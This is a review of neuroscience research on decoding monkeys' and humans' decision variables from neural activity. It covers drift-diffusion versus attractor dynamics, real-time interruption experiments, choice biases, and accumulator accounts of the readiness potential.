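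Their direction signal also appeared about 100 milliseconds before the choice signal in the other neurons and was correlated with that signal's later values, so LIP may do the adding itself. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 77 neurons and the correlation was below 0.1. In their reply to reviewers, Steinemann and colleagues called the finding intriguing but not a key claim of the paper.

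### A few neurons that the weights did not reveal

Neurons with response fields over the left target made up only 9 to 21 per cent of those recorded in each session, but their simple average contained nearly all the information about the decision found in the larger population. Controlling for this average at 550 milliseconds reduced the predictive power of earlier whole-population signals almost as much as controlling for those signals' own later values did.

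A high decoder weight was a poor guide to whether a neuron belonged to this group, partly because only about one neuron in seven did. In the ramp direction, the left-target neurons' weights were at the 71st percentile on average but were spread over the whole range. A randomly chosen left-target neuron had a higher weight than a randomly chosen neuron outside the group about 74 per cent of the time. The researchers could identify the group because they had also recorded the neurons in a simpler task, in which the monkey looked at single targets in various places.

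Part of the reason is that the other neurons also contained weak information about the choice. But weights can also mislead more generally, because regression weights a neuron by how useful it is in combination with others. Suppose neuron A's firing reflects the decision plus some noise, and neuron B's firing reflects only the same noise. Subtracting B from A leaves the decision, so B receives a weight as large as A's, although B alone contains no information about the decision.

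Steinemann and colleagues imagined a researcher who has the same recordings but has never tested where the neurons' response fields lie. That researcher could find the drift-diffusion signal with any of several decoders, and might conclude that it is spread across a diverse population. They would have no reason to look for a small group of similar neurons whose average activity gives nearly the same signal.

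### Separating dynamics from tuning

A weighted sum works best if each neuron's firing rate changes in proportion to the decision variable. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) did not assume this proportionality in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*. They analysed PMd recordings from two monkeys that judged whether a static checkerboard had more red or more green squares. The monkeys touched the target of the matching colour as soon as they were ready.

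The model contains a hidden decision variable x, which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and changes according to

dx = −DΦ′(x) dt + √(2D) dW.

The potential Φ(x) is the height of a landscape, and Φ′(x) is its slope. x tends to roll downhill, while noise of strength D moves it randomly. x starts each trial at a value drawn from a starting distribution, and the trial ends when x reaches −1 or +1. If the landscape is a straight slope, this is the ordinary drift-diffusion model. If it has a well in the middle, x stays there until noise pushes it out on one side, which produces a step in x.

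Each neuron also has a tuning curve, which gives its firing rate at every value of x. The table shows three invented neurons on a trial where x rises steadily from 0 to 1.

| Value of x | Neuron A (spikes per second) | Neuron B (spikes per second) | Neuron C (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 21 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 59 | 35 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 20 |

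Neuron A's firing rate ramps, neuron B's changes almost in a step, and neuron C's rises and then falls, although all three follow the same smooth change in the decision variable x. Anyone who inferred the dynamics from neuron B alone would conclude that x had jumped.

Genkin and colleagues estimated the potential, noise, starting distribution and tuning curves together by finding the combination that made the recorded spikes most probable. They let only the potential vary with the side and difficulty of the stimulus. The fit used each trial's end time but not the monkey's choice. To avoid mistaking noise for structure, they fitted two halves of the trials separately and kept only as much detail in the potential as both halves supported.

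Separating dynamics from tuning depends on assuming that the noise is equally strong at every value of x. Without this assumption, stretching the scale of x in some places and compressing it in others would change both the landscape and the tuning curves but leave the predicted spikes the same.

The researchers also used the model to test whether all the neurons follow the same path on a given trial, a question that recordings from one neuron at a time had left open. They inferred x from all the neurons but one and used it to predict the firing of the remaining neuron. In one monkey, this worked better than using that neuron's own average response for the same choice and difficulty, so a shared path is well supported. In the other monkey, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant, so a shared path is less certain.

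### One barrier, on the way to the wrong choice

The fitted potentials had a consistent shape. The decision variable, x, began near the top of a nearly straight slope down to the correct choice. A single barrier separated the start from the wrong choice, so an error occurred only when noise pushed x over the barrier. Easy stimuli gave steeper slopes and higher barriers. Of the sessions where the fit succeeded, 9 of 11 in one monkey and all 13 in the other showed exactly one barrier in every condition.

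Genkin and colleagues interpreted this landscape as an attractor mechanism. They recovered the same single barrier when they applied their method to spikes simulated with Wang's attractor network. The landscape doesn't fit a pure ramp, which needs a straight slope all the way across, or a step, which needs a well in the middle.

The fitted potentials were close to parabolas. On a parabolic hill, the downhill push is proportional to the distance from the top, so the drift has the form c + λx. The PMd result therefore corresponds to accumulators that inhibit each other more strongly than they leak, so any lead tends to grow.

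The researchers predicted each choice by inferring the path of x on that trial and noting which end it had reached when the hand moved. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on leftward and rightward choices, so a monkey's tendency to be correct could not inflate it. The median was 89.9 per cent in one monkey and 73.2 per cent in the other. Both figures were higher than a logistic regression achieved when trained directly on the choices, which supports the idea that x represents the decision.

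The comparison slightly favoured the model, which used all the spikes until the hand moved, whereas the regression used only the first half second after the stimulus appeared. The regression also had 42 inputs per neuron, which is a lot to fit when some conditions contained few errors. The accuracies come from favourable cases, because the researchers kept only units with above-median selectivity for the choice and left out six of the 30 sessions, in which the model did not fit properly.

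Accuracy also depends little on the shape of the landscape. When the researchers replaced the potentials and tuning curves with straight lines, median accuracy was 90.0 per cent in the first monkey and 67.0 per cent in the second, a small change at most. The evidence for the barrier comes from the spikes. Straightening only the potentials lowered the log-likelihood of the recorded spikes in every session, by a median of 96 in one monkey and 59 in the other. A drop of 3 makes the data about 20 times less probable. Replacing the potentials with parabolas lowered the log-likelihood by only 12 and 10. These tests simplified a model that had already been fitted, so a drift-diffusion model fitted from scratch might do better than the straightened version.

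### Diffusion in LIP and an attractor in PMd

The two findings conflict less than their labels suggest. Roxin and Ledberg (2008), in *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, showed that attractor networks can generally be reduced to a one-dimensional diffusion equation in which the drift depends on x. The question is then how strong that dependence is in each area. For example, *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) recovered two attractors with a dividing line between them from a simulated decision network, yet the paths towards the attractors still separated gradually according to the strength of the evidence. When the evidence was weak, the network moved along the dividing line until fluctuations pushed it to one side.

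The growth of variance offers a way to measure this dependence. If a lead grows at a rate of λ per second, the variance after t seconds is

s²(e^(2λt) − 1) / (2λ).

With λ at 2, the variance reaches 0.58s² after 300 milliseconds, compared with 0.30s² for pure diffusion. In LIP, the variance grew more slowly than pure diffusion predicts, which is evidence against strong growth of this kind early in the decision. This evidence is not conclusive, because the bound and the limits on firing rates could have hidden some of the growth.

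The analyses also covered different parts of the decision. The variance and correlation tests in LIP used the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation and the weakest motion, to limit the bound's influence. The PMd model covered the whole period up to the hand movement, including the final approach to a choice, where an attractor should have its clearest effect. The signals differed too, since the LIP signal represented the accumulated evidence for one option, whereas x in the PMd model ran from one option to the other.

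The stimuli may matter too. Moving dots supply new evidence throughout the trial, so a circuit that quickly amplified an early lead would underweight later evidence. A static checkerboard shows all its evidence at once, so waiting helps only by averaging out noise within the brain. Static images might therefore produce faster, more abrupt decisions.

Yoshida, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Single-trial latent neural population dynamics in frontal eye field*, looked for abrupt transitions with an even briefer stimulus. They recorded 244 to 392 units in the frontal eye field while two monkeys judged the orientation of a striped patch. After decoding a DV on each trial, they fitted hidden Markov models, which describe a signal as a sequence of discrete states. If the DV changed in a single step, a model would need only three states, one neutral and one for each choice. The best models had many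 states with smooth transitions between them, which Yoshida and colleagues considered more consistent with diffusion than with stepping.

Static stimuli therefore do not necessarily produce steps. Counting states also avoids the ambiguity in the LIP tests, because one large jump and many small changes can produce the same variance and correlations but require different numbers of states. But activity moving down the curved landscape found in PMd would also pass smoothly through many states, so the result is consistent with both pure diffusion and an attractor.

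The areas may also differ. Steinemann and colleagues pointed out that single trials show drift-diffusion in LIP but bursts in the superior colliculus, although their averages across trials are similar. Like the colliculus, PMd could amplify a lead that builds up more evenly elsewhere. This could be tested directly by recording from LIP and PMd in the same monkeys, with both moving and static stimuli, and fitting the same flexible model to each area. If the potential were straight in LIP and curved in PMd whatever the stimulus, the difference would be between the areas. If its shape changed with the stimulus in both areas, the task would better explain the difference.

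## Experiments that act on the decoded decision in real time

If a monkey answers 800 milliseconds after a decoder has shown it leaning right, its choice also reflects the evidence it saw in between. To find out what the monkey would have chosen at the earlier moment, an experimenter has to end the trial then and prompt it to choose. The experimenter can then check whether the decoded leaning correctly predicted the choice.

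Peixoto and colleagues decoded the decision variable (DV) while two monkeys were still watching moving dots, and used its value to determine when the dots disappeared. With a real-time decoder, experimenters can end a trial at any chosen state of the DV, including rare ones, whereas offline studies had to rely on trials that happened to end at a useful moment.

### Decoding fast enough to interrupt

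On ordinary trials the dots lasted 500 to 1,200 milliseconds, and the monkey then waited for a go cue before reaching for one of two targets. On interrupted trials a computer switched the dots off as soon as the DV met a preset condition, and the monkey had to answer at once. The computer calculated the DV from the previous 50 to 100 milliseconds of spikes on the 192 channels in PMd and primary motor cortex, and could stop the dots within 34 milliseconds. According to Stanford's news account, Krishna Shenoy's laboratory had developed the signal processing to help people with paralysis.

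The researchers fitted the linear decoder's weights to earlier recordings. They used one set of weights for the first 14 sessions with monkey H, one of the two monkeys. In both monkeys, the real-time decoder's average accuracy was within 2 percentage points of that of an equivalent decoder applied offline.

Decoding accuracy was near chance when the dots appeared. It began to rise after about 175 milliseconds in monkey H and 215 in monkey F, and Peixoto and colleagues put the start of single-trial prediction at roughly 250 milliseconds. For the longest stimuli, accuracy reached 99 and 98 per cent in the two monkeys. By then the monkeys had probably already made their decision on most trials, so the intermediate readings are more informative about deliberation than these high figures.

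### Testing the decoder's confidence

In the first experiment, the computer stopped the dots when the DV reached a preset distance from zero, between 0.5 and 5. Under the logistic formula, a DV of 1 should predict the choice correctly 73 per cent of the time, and a DV of 2, 88 per cent. Peixoto and colleagues sorted 5,876 trials into six groups by the size of the DV at the stop, and compared each group's actual accuracy with the accuracy the formula predicted. The average difference was 1.7 percentage points in monkey H and 1.9 in monkey F.

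A decoder is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. Calibration differs from accuracy, so a decoder that gave its prediction a 95 per cent probability on every trial and was right on 80 per cent would be fairly accurate but badly calibrated. Stopping when the DV reaches a preset value is also a demanding test, because the DV is most likely to reach that value when random spiking pushes it up. If such noise had contributed much, the monkeys would have chosen the predicted target less often than the formula implies.

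The match was close but depended slightly on how the DV had reached its value. At the same DV, accuracy differed modestly between strong and weak motion, and the DV's rate of change also helped predict the choice.

The prediction also became steadily less accurate as the researchers used activity from further back than 100 milliseconds before the stop. Even the latest reading could not reflect all the evidence that would affect the answer, because motion took about 170 to 180 milliseconds to influence the recorded neurons. The motion shown just before the dots disappeared had not yet affected them.

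A decoder could score well by following the stimulus, since strong rightward motion usually leads to a rightward choice. To check this, Peixoto and colleagues first predicted choices from motion energy, a measure of the motion in the dots on each trial, including chance fluctuations. These predictions were correct on 74.5 per cent of trials in monkey H and 71.5 per cent in monkey F. Adding the average decision variable (DV) for that coherence and time improved accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. Adding the single-trial DV improved it by more than 10 points, with a substantial gain when motion was weak. The single-trial DV alone predicted choices almost as well as all three together.

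Among trials with the same coherence and direction, fluctuations in motion energy explained very little of the variation in the DV. The decoder's extra information about the choice therefore came mostly from variation within the monkey's brain, not from chance bursts of motion on the screen. Possible sources include noise in the accumulation of evidence, shifts of attention and a passing preference for one reach.

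### Stopping after a reversal

In the second experiment, the computer stopped the dots after the DV changed sign. For a sign change to count as a possible change of mind, the DV had to keep its sign for a minimum time and move a minimum distance from zero. There were 985 such reversals in monkey H and 1,727 in monkey F, or 2,712 in all.

The Simons Foundation's *A Step Toward Mind Reading* (2018), an account by two of the researchers, reports that reversals occurred on only 5 to 10 per cent of trials. If the dots had stopped at random times within a 700-millisecond range, they would have stopped within 50 milliseconds after a reversal in only about one case in 14. Collecting as many cases offline would have taken about 14 times as many trials.

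The reversals were more frequent when motion was weak and became rarer later in the trial. They ended in a correct choice more than twice as often as in an error (530 versus 242 in monkey H, and 1,046 versus 443 in monkey F). They also happened earlier when motion was stronger, which Peixoto and colleagues had not seen reported before. Decoding noise can produce several of these patterns, as in the offline recordings, so the more important test is whether the monkeys' answers matched the new leaning.

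In monkey F, the average gap between predicted and observed accuracy after a reversal was 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 on the trials of the first experiment. In monkey H it was 9.3 points, and the monkey chose the predicted target less often than the DV implied. With a gap of that size, a predicted accuracy of 88 per cent would correspond to an observed accuracy of about 79 per cent. The 2018 account described predictions after a reversal as nearly as accurate as those on other trials, which fits monkey F better than monkey H.

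Peixoto and colleagues concluded that monkey H's choices depended on the path of the DV as well as its endpoint. The monkey's initial leaning might, for example, have persisted in neurons that the arrays did not record. Noise could also have contributed, because a rule triggered by a reversal will sometimes select moments when random spiking has pushed the DV across zero.

The monkey's answer tests only the second leaning. The evidence for the first comes from other trials, on which the computer stopped the dots at a similar DV. Calibration implies that on about 12 of every 100 trials with a DV of 2 in favour of left, the monkey would choose right if asked immediately. If the monkey had been leaning right all along on those 12 trials, the DV would probably cross zero later as the decoder's reading improved, and the trials would look like changes of mind.

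Requiring each leaning to last for some time removes many of these cases, because random spiking seldom misleads a decoder in the same direction for long. But the experiment had nothing like the forced choices that Kaufman and colleagues used to estimate the rate of false reversals. An experimenter also cannot check both leanings on one trial, because checking the first ends the trial before the second can appear.

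### Pulses at a known decision variable

The direct test of commitment is to add evidence and see whether it still affects the choice. Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008) did this with weak pulses of motion at random times, over 18,017 trials with one monkey. On trials lasting at least 700 milliseconds, the later half of the pulses had no measurable effect. That could mean the monkey had accumulated enough evidence by then, or that it needed less as time passed. Pulses at random times cannot easily separate the two explanations, because accumulated evidence and elapsed time tend to grow together.

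In their third experiment, Peixoto and colleagues triggered a 200-millisecond motion pulse when the DV reached 1, 2, 3 or 4 in either direction. The pulse added rightward or leftward motion, chosen at random, to the dots' weak motion, and the dots disappeared when it ended. It changed coherence by only 2 percentage points for monkey H and 4.5 for monkey F. The pulses did not affect reward, and the researchers kept them weak so that the monkeys would not notice them and change strategy.

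Over about 39,500 trials, the pulses shifted choices slightly but reliably in the direction of the pulse. The researchers used the DV's value 170 or 180 milliseconds after the pulse began as a baseline, since the new evidence should have reached the recorded neurons by then. They compared how far the DV moved from that baseline after rightward and leftward pulses. The DV moved less when it was already far from zero.

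This comparison still confounded the DV with time, because high values usually came later in the trial. Suppose a pulse shifts choices by 6 percentage points early in the trial and 2 points late, regardless of the DV. If three quarters of the low-DV pulses come early and three quarters of the high-DV pulses come late, the average effect will be 5 points at low DV and 3 at high DV, even though only time affects the size of the shift.

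Peixoto and colleagues therefore divided the trials into eight groups by stimulus duration and subtracted the average pulse effect for each group and motion strength. Any remaining variation with the DV could not be due to differences in duration between the groups. They then subtracted the average effect at each level of the DV to isolate the effect of time. In the pooled data, pulses had less influence both at high DV and late in the trial.

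The evidence for an effect of time was stronger, and it was clear in each monkey for both choices and the DV. The effect of the DV's distance from zero was significant in only one of the four corresponding tests, but it was significant in all four when the researchers also accounted for whether the DV agreed with the direction of the motion.

### What the pulses say about bounds

A pulse moved the decision variable (DV) less when the DV was already high. Peixoto and colleagues took this as direct evidence for a bound that ends accumulation, because if the brain added up evidence without a bound, a pulse should move the DV by the same amount whatever the DV's starting value.

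The effect on choices is weaker evidence for a bound, because it should shrink at high DV even without one. Adding 0.3 to a DV of 0 raises the probability of the favoured choice from 50 to 57 per cent, but adding it to a DV of 3 raises the probability only from 95 to 96 per cent. The change in the DV itself avoids this problem, though it could still shrink for another reason, such as neurons approaching their maximum firing rates.

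A fixed bound can explain why pulses lose influence at high DV, but it can't explain a separate effect of time. With a falling bound, a DV of 2 might be too low to end the decision at 300 milliseconds but high enough at 900. Peixoto and colleagues concluded that their results rule out drift-diffusion models with fixed bounds. They also rejected models in which two options compete without any rule for ending the decision, and favoured models with falling bounds or an urgency signal.

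That conclusion depends on how accurately the decoder measures the decision. Imagine a fixed bound that 10 per cent of trials have reached by 300 milliseconds and 60 per cent by 900. The decoder is noisy, so it sometimes reads 2 on a trial that has already reached the bound, say half as often as on a trial that has not. Among readings of 2, the share from finished decisions is then

0.10 × 0.5 / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 0.05

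at 300 milliseconds, and

0.60 × 0.5 / (0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40) = 0.43

at 900. Pulses would lose much of their average influence over time at the same decoded value, although the bound never moved. A falling bound explains the result more simply if the DV is a close measure of the decision, but the pulse experiment alone does not exclude a fixed bound combined with a noisy reading.

### Other neural evidence for falling bounds

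Recordings from LIP suggest how neurons could produce a lower or falling bound. Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, trained two monkeys to favour either speed or accuracy. In the accuracy condition, they delayed the reward after quick answers so that the monkeys gained little by rushing. In a model fitted to the monkeys' behaviour, the amount of evidence required for a decision was 58 per cent lower in the speed condition for one monkey and 23 per cent lower for the other.

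LIP neurons reached about the same firing rate just before the eye movement in both conditions, although one might expect speed pressure to lower it. Under speed pressure, the neurons fired more from early in the trial, and their firing climbed faster at every motion strength. Changing the motion strength had about the same effect on how fast firing climbed in both conditions, so the evidence had not become more influential. An extra signal, unrelated to the direction of the dots, had brought the neurons closer to a fixed threshold, so they needed less evidence to reach it.

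A decoder that measures the difference between left and right would largely miss a signal that raises both sides equally, but it could show the signal's effect, because slow decisions would end with a smaller difference. *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans* tests this with signals of movement preparation in people. When people faced a deadline, the difference between the two sides of the brain just before the response was smaller on slower trials. The researchers found no reliable change when people could respond freely. Deadlines may therefore lead people to use a falling bound that they do not use otherwise, and a review, *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, similarly limits its conclusion to "certain contexts".

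### A high reading is not the same as commitment

Peixoto and colleagues inferred commitment from the height of the DV, but the two don't always match. A monkey may lean strongly to the right and still respond to new evidence, or commit to the right after weak evidence because time is short.

In the rat recordings described earlier, Luo and colleagues identified commitment by a change in how the neurons represented the decision. Their model gave each neuron one weight while the rat accumulated evidence from clicks and another after it committed. Activity moved along one direction while the clicks drove it, then turned sharply and continued in a largely perpendicular direction under the network's own dynamics. A decoder trained only on the first direction could miss this turn.

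The random clicks served as natural pulses, and they abruptly lost their influence at the inferred moment of commitment. When Luo and colleagues aligned trials to the start of the sound instead, the clicks' influence followed only a smooth curve. This test is sharper than comparing early and late pulses, but the model identified a time of commitment on only 34.7 per cent of trials. The researchers ran the model on recordings after the fact, so they did not use the inferred moment to trigger new evidence.

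Human data also suggest that committing to a choice stops the accumulation of evidence but not the processing of the stimulus. In *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, participants judged a series of oriented images while the experimenters recorded electrical activity from the scalp. After participants had probably committed, their brain activity represented the accumulated evidence less precisely but each image's orientation just as precisely.

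### What the real-time decoder measures

Peixoto and colleagues' DV describes a choice between two targets with a single number. A value near zero could mean that the monkey has little evidence, or that it has prepared both reaches about equally. With three or more options, an experimenter would need several numbers to describe which options the monkey is still considering.

The monkeys also knew from the start which reach would report which direction, so the DV could include preparation for the movement. Decoders trained while the dots were on worked well just before the go cue, and vice versa, which suggests that the two periods share a signal. Decoders trained during the reach worked poorly at other times, so the earlier signal was not just a weak version of the movement command. It may have combined accumulated evidence with a growing plan to move, and calibration cannot separate the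 two if both predict the same reach.

In these experiments, the computer changed what the monkeys saw, so it could affect the DV only through their vision. *A real-time all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* (Zhang, Dzialecka and colleagues, 2025) instead stimulated neurons directly with light, using a decoder's predictions to time the stimulation. Seven mice felt a rough or smooth surface with their whiskers and licked one of two spouts to report which it was. Shortly before the cue to respond, the decoder predicted from activity in touch-sensitive cortex whether the mouse would answer correctly.

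On half of the trials with a predicted error, Zhang and colleagues used light to activate neurons that preferred the surface the mouse was touching. On a third of the trials with a predicted correct answer, they activated neurons that preferred the other surface. The stimulation moved the population's activity along the decoder's axis, but they observed no change in the mice's choices. They may have stimulated too few neurons to affect the choice, or stimulated them after other areas had settled it. In either case, the stimulation could change the decoder's reading without changing what the mouse was going to do.

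## Prediction before the evidence arrives: biases, starting states and self-timed actions

When the dots appear, decoders usually predict the choice at close to chance, but in some recordings they do slightly better. The monkey may have already decided, or it may start with a bias that makes one option more likely but that evidence can still overcome. A decoder's accuracy on one kind of trial can't separate these explanations, but they predict different results as the evidence gets stronger.

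### A start that favours one option 60 to 40

Take the earlier drift-diffusion example, with bounds at +1 and −1, and let x start at +0.2 instead of 0. Without any net motion, the probability of reaching the bound for right first is the distance from the other bound divided by the distance between the bounds, or 1.2/2 = 0.60. With a drift of v and a start at x₀, the probability is

P(right) = (1 − e^(−2v(a + x₀)/s²)) / (1 − e^(−4va/s²)).

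Now suppose that x starts at +0.2 on half the trials and at −0.2 on the rest, and that a decoder reads the starting value perfectly and always predicts the favoured option.

| Coherence | Favoured option chosen, motion agrees | Favoured option chosen, motion disagrees | Decoder's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3.2% | 78% | 40% | 59% |
| 12.8% | 98% | 7% | 53% |
| 51.2% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

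At 0 per cent coherence, the decoder predicts the choice correctly on 60 per cent of trials, and its DV of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, is well calibrated. But the decision has not yet been made, because x still has to cover four fifths of the distance to the favoured bound. At 12.8 per cent coherence, motion in the other direction reverses the initial leaning on 93 per cent of trials.

Early decisions would produce a different pattern. Suppose the monkey decides before the dots appear on a fifth of trials, ignores the motion on those trials, and has no leaning on the others. A decoder that detects the early decisions would be right on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent of trials at every coherence, and the monkey would make errors on 10 per cent of even the easiest trials. The same ambiguity between a leaning and an early decision arises when a probe predicts a language model's answer before the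 model has written any reasoning.

### Bias in prefrontal cortex

Mochol, Kiani and Moreno-Bote (2021), in *Prefrontal cortex represents heuristics that shape choice bias*, reanalysed recordings of 169 to 250 units at a time from area 8Ar in two monkeys, and trained a decoder on the 800 milliseconds before the dots appeared. The results matched what a bias would produce. The decoder predicted the coming choice on 52 per cent of all trials and 54 per cent of difficult ones, where chance was 50 per cent, but did no better than chance on easy trials.

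If early decisions explained the 54 per cent, the monkeys must have decided early on at least 8 per cent of trials. About half of those decisions would have been wrong, so the monkeys would have erred on 4 per cent of trials even with the strongest motion. They actually erred on 0.2 and 2.8 per cent of those trials.

The bias had two parts. Each monkey preferred one target for tens to hundreds of trials before its preference reversed, and its last choice and reward also affected its next choice. Neither tendency helped, because the direction of motion did not depend on earlier trials, but together they lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

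Mochol and colleagues estimated the bias on each trial from the monkey's behaviour, then trained a second decoder to predict that estimate from the same neural activity. The sign of the decoded bias predicted the next choice on 54 per cent of all trials, compared with 52 per cent for the decoder trained on choices. Combining the two decoders was not significantly better than using the bias decoder alone, so the monkeys' recent behaviour could account for all of the early prediction. The bias decoder may have done better because its training labels were less noisy. The choices depended mostly on motion the monkey had not yet seen, which adds noise when a decoder is trained on activity from before the dots appear.

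Once the dots appeared, the bias remained in the DV as an offset in favour of one target. The offset lasted longer when motion was weak and vanished towards the end of the stimulus. A bounded accumulator with a biased start would behave the same way, because strong evidence takes it to a bound sooner, wherever it began.

### When a bias pays

A bias can also be a sensible response to unequal rewards. If a correct rightward choice earns a monkey twice as much juice as a correct leftward one, the expected rewards are equal when the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of left. The monkey should therefore choose right unless the odds favour left by more than that. In log odds, this is an offset of ln 2, about 0.69, towards right.

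In *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning*, Nogueira, Esteki and colleagues recorded from lateral prefrontal cortex while monkeys learned a motion task in which the rewards switched unpredictably between favouring left and right. At first the monkeys took several trials to adjust. After training, a single unexpected outcome changed both their choice bias and their reaction times.

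The change in reward context shifted the population's activity mainly along the axis that represented accumulated evidence, so the same fixed weights could produce different choice tendencies in the two contexts. A decoder of this kind would indicate a leaning towards the better-rewarded side, even though that leaning reflects the reward the monkey expects rather than what it has seen.

A reward bias may not be visible before the evidence arrives. *Frontal eye field and caudate neurons make different contributions* distinguishes a shift in the starting value from a constant addition to the drift. It reports that monkeys' reward biases combined changes in drift with changes in the relative heights of the bounds, and notes that a shifted start can represent the change in relative bound height. In the worked example, an extra drift of 0.20 per second also produces a 60 to 40 preference at 0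 per cent coherence, but x would start every trial at zero, so a decoder applied before the dots appear would predict choices only at chance.

### Readiness without a direction

Activity before the stimulus can also predict when a monkey will answer without predicting which answer it will give. Boucher, Wang and colleagues analysed PMd recordings from two monkeys doing the red-green checkerboard task described earlier (*Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, 2023). The red and green targets swapped sides at random between trials and appeared 400 to 1,000 milliseconds before the checkerboard.

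Across 51 sessions, the difficulty of the checkerboard explained an average of 6.3 per cent of the variance in reaction time. Adding the spikes recorded just before the checkerboard appeared raised this to 13.7 per cent, so the starting state of PMd contributed about as much as the stimulus. Yet the same activity predicted the choice correctly on 50.08 per cent of trials, where chance was 50. Accuracy was also at chance within both the fastest and the slowest responses to the hardest checkerboards.

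A single running total with two bounds cannot easily produce this result, because starting closer to one bound speeds up that choice and slows the other. In a race model, both totals can start closer to their bounds, which makes both choices faster and favours neither. An urgency signal present before the stimulus would have this effect, and Boucher and colleagues suggested it as one explanation. They also considered variation in non-decision time, which could explain the reaction times but not why activity differed before the stimulus.

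Part of the variation came from the previous trial. Correct responses took an average of 487 milliseconds after an error and 446 after another correct response, and activity before the checkerboard differed accordingly. The starting state did not favour either answer, but once the checkerboard appeared, the difference in activity between left and right choices grew faster on trials with a "fast" starting state, even when the stimulus was equally difficult.

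Boucher and colleagues cautioned that PMd activity might predict choices before the stimulus in other tasks. In their task, the targets swapped sides at random, so the monkeys had little reason to prepare a particular reach in advance. In earlier recordings from LIP, activity before the dots appeared predicted choices when the motion was weak.

### Self-timed movements in people

In some human experiments, participants have no stimulus to judge and decide only when to move. In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage on the scalp that begins a second or more before such a movement. The signal is small, so researchers find it by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them.

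Benjamin Libet later asked people to watch a fast clock, move whenever they felt like it, and report where the clock hand was when they first felt the urge. The readiness potential began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many researchers concluded that the brain starts a voluntary movement before the person is aware of intending it.

Chun Siong Soon and colleagues extended the question to the choice of action in 2008. People lay in a brain scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they wished, while a stream of letters let them report when they had decided. About seven seconds before the reported decision, activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted which button they would press. The predictions were only about 60 per cent accurate, where chance would be 50 per cent.

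Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1,019 units in 12 people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients did Libet's task and reported feeling the urge to press a key an average of 193 milliseconds before they pressed it. Of 760 units in the medial frontal lobe, 17 per cent fired at a different rate in the last 400 milliseconds before the urge than they had between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before it.

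The decoder had to distinguish activity shortly before the urge from the earlier baseline, with chance at 50 per cent. Using 37 units recorded together in one session, it was right 73 per cent of the time half a second before the urge. With 512 units pooled from different patients, accuracy was nearly 90 per cent half a second before the urge and more than 70 per cent a full second before. Pooling treats trials from different people as if they had happened in one brain, and assumes that the units vary independently. Neurons in the same brain share some of their noise, so 512 neurons in one person might give lower accuracy.

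In the main version of the task, everyone pressed the same key with the same finger, so these figures are about the timing of an urge, not a choice between options. Another three patients also chose which hand to use, and the recorded population predicted the hand well above chance, but this sample contained only 83 units.

Telling two selected periods apart is also easier than forecasting a movement. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 80 per cent of periods just before the urge to move and 80 per cent of earlier periods, and someone runs it on each half-second of a six-second wait. Only the last of the 12 half-seconds comes just before the urge. On average, the decoder would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 false ones per trial, so only 27 per cent of its alarms would come just before the urge.

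### How random fluctuations average into a build-up

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the early part of the readiness potential reflects random fluctuations in brain activity and not a decision to move. Their model is a leaky accumulator,

dx = (I − kx) dt + s dW,

which triggers a movement when x reaches a threshold. I is a weak, constant push that represents the instruction to move at some point. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, below the threshold, and the person would never move. With noise, x wanders around that level and crosses the threshold at an unpredictable moment.

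The build-up appears because researchers average backwards from the movement. Every trial in the average ends at the threshold, and since x changes gradually, it tends to have been high shortly before. Suppose the process has no threshold, and one selects all the moments when x happens to be at some high level B. If m = I/k is its usual level, the average value τ seconds earlier is

m + (B − m)e^(−kτ).

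With a leak of 0.5 per second, the average is 37 per cent of the way from m to B two seconds before the selected moment, and 61 per cent of the way one second before. The noise never favoured one direction, and the average falls back along the same curve after that moment, although the rise makes it look as if x had been heading for B. In the model, each trial ends at the first crossing, which makes the last part of the rise steeper.

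Schurger and colleagues chose the threshold, push and leak that best matched how long people waited before moving. With those values, the model reproduced the average readiness potential of 14 people, explaining 96 per cent of its variance up to 150 milliseconds before the movement. On their account, the threshold is crossed at about that point, close to when people reported feeling the urge to move, which was on average 152 milliseconds before the movement. If so, Libet's early build-up would no longer imply an early decision.

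The model also predicts that the fluctuations continue when no movement is coming. To test this, the researchers interrupted people with clicks at random times and asked them to press the button as fast as possible after each click. The fastest third of responses followed a more negative voltage in the half-second before the click than the slowest third did, similar to the negative shift in a readiness potential. The participants could not have been preparing for the click, and fast responses were no more common late in the trial than early.

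This result resembles the one in monkey PMd, where activity before an unpredictable stimulus predicted how soon the monkey would move. It shows that background activity affects the speed of a response, but it is weaker evidence that the same activity triggers uncued movements, because slow changes in alertness could also make people respond faster. Schurger and colleagues said they had shown what the readiness potential could reflect, but had not proved that it does.

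### Replies, and what the model leaves open

A later paper, *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), found a pattern that the original model does not fully explain. People waiting for a visual target either chose when to skip ahead or skipped on instruction. The scalp signal became more similar from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but more so before self-initiated ones. A leaky accumulator could reproduce this only if its input noise also fell before a self-initiated action. This suggests some consistent preparation, even if chance still affects the exact moment of action.

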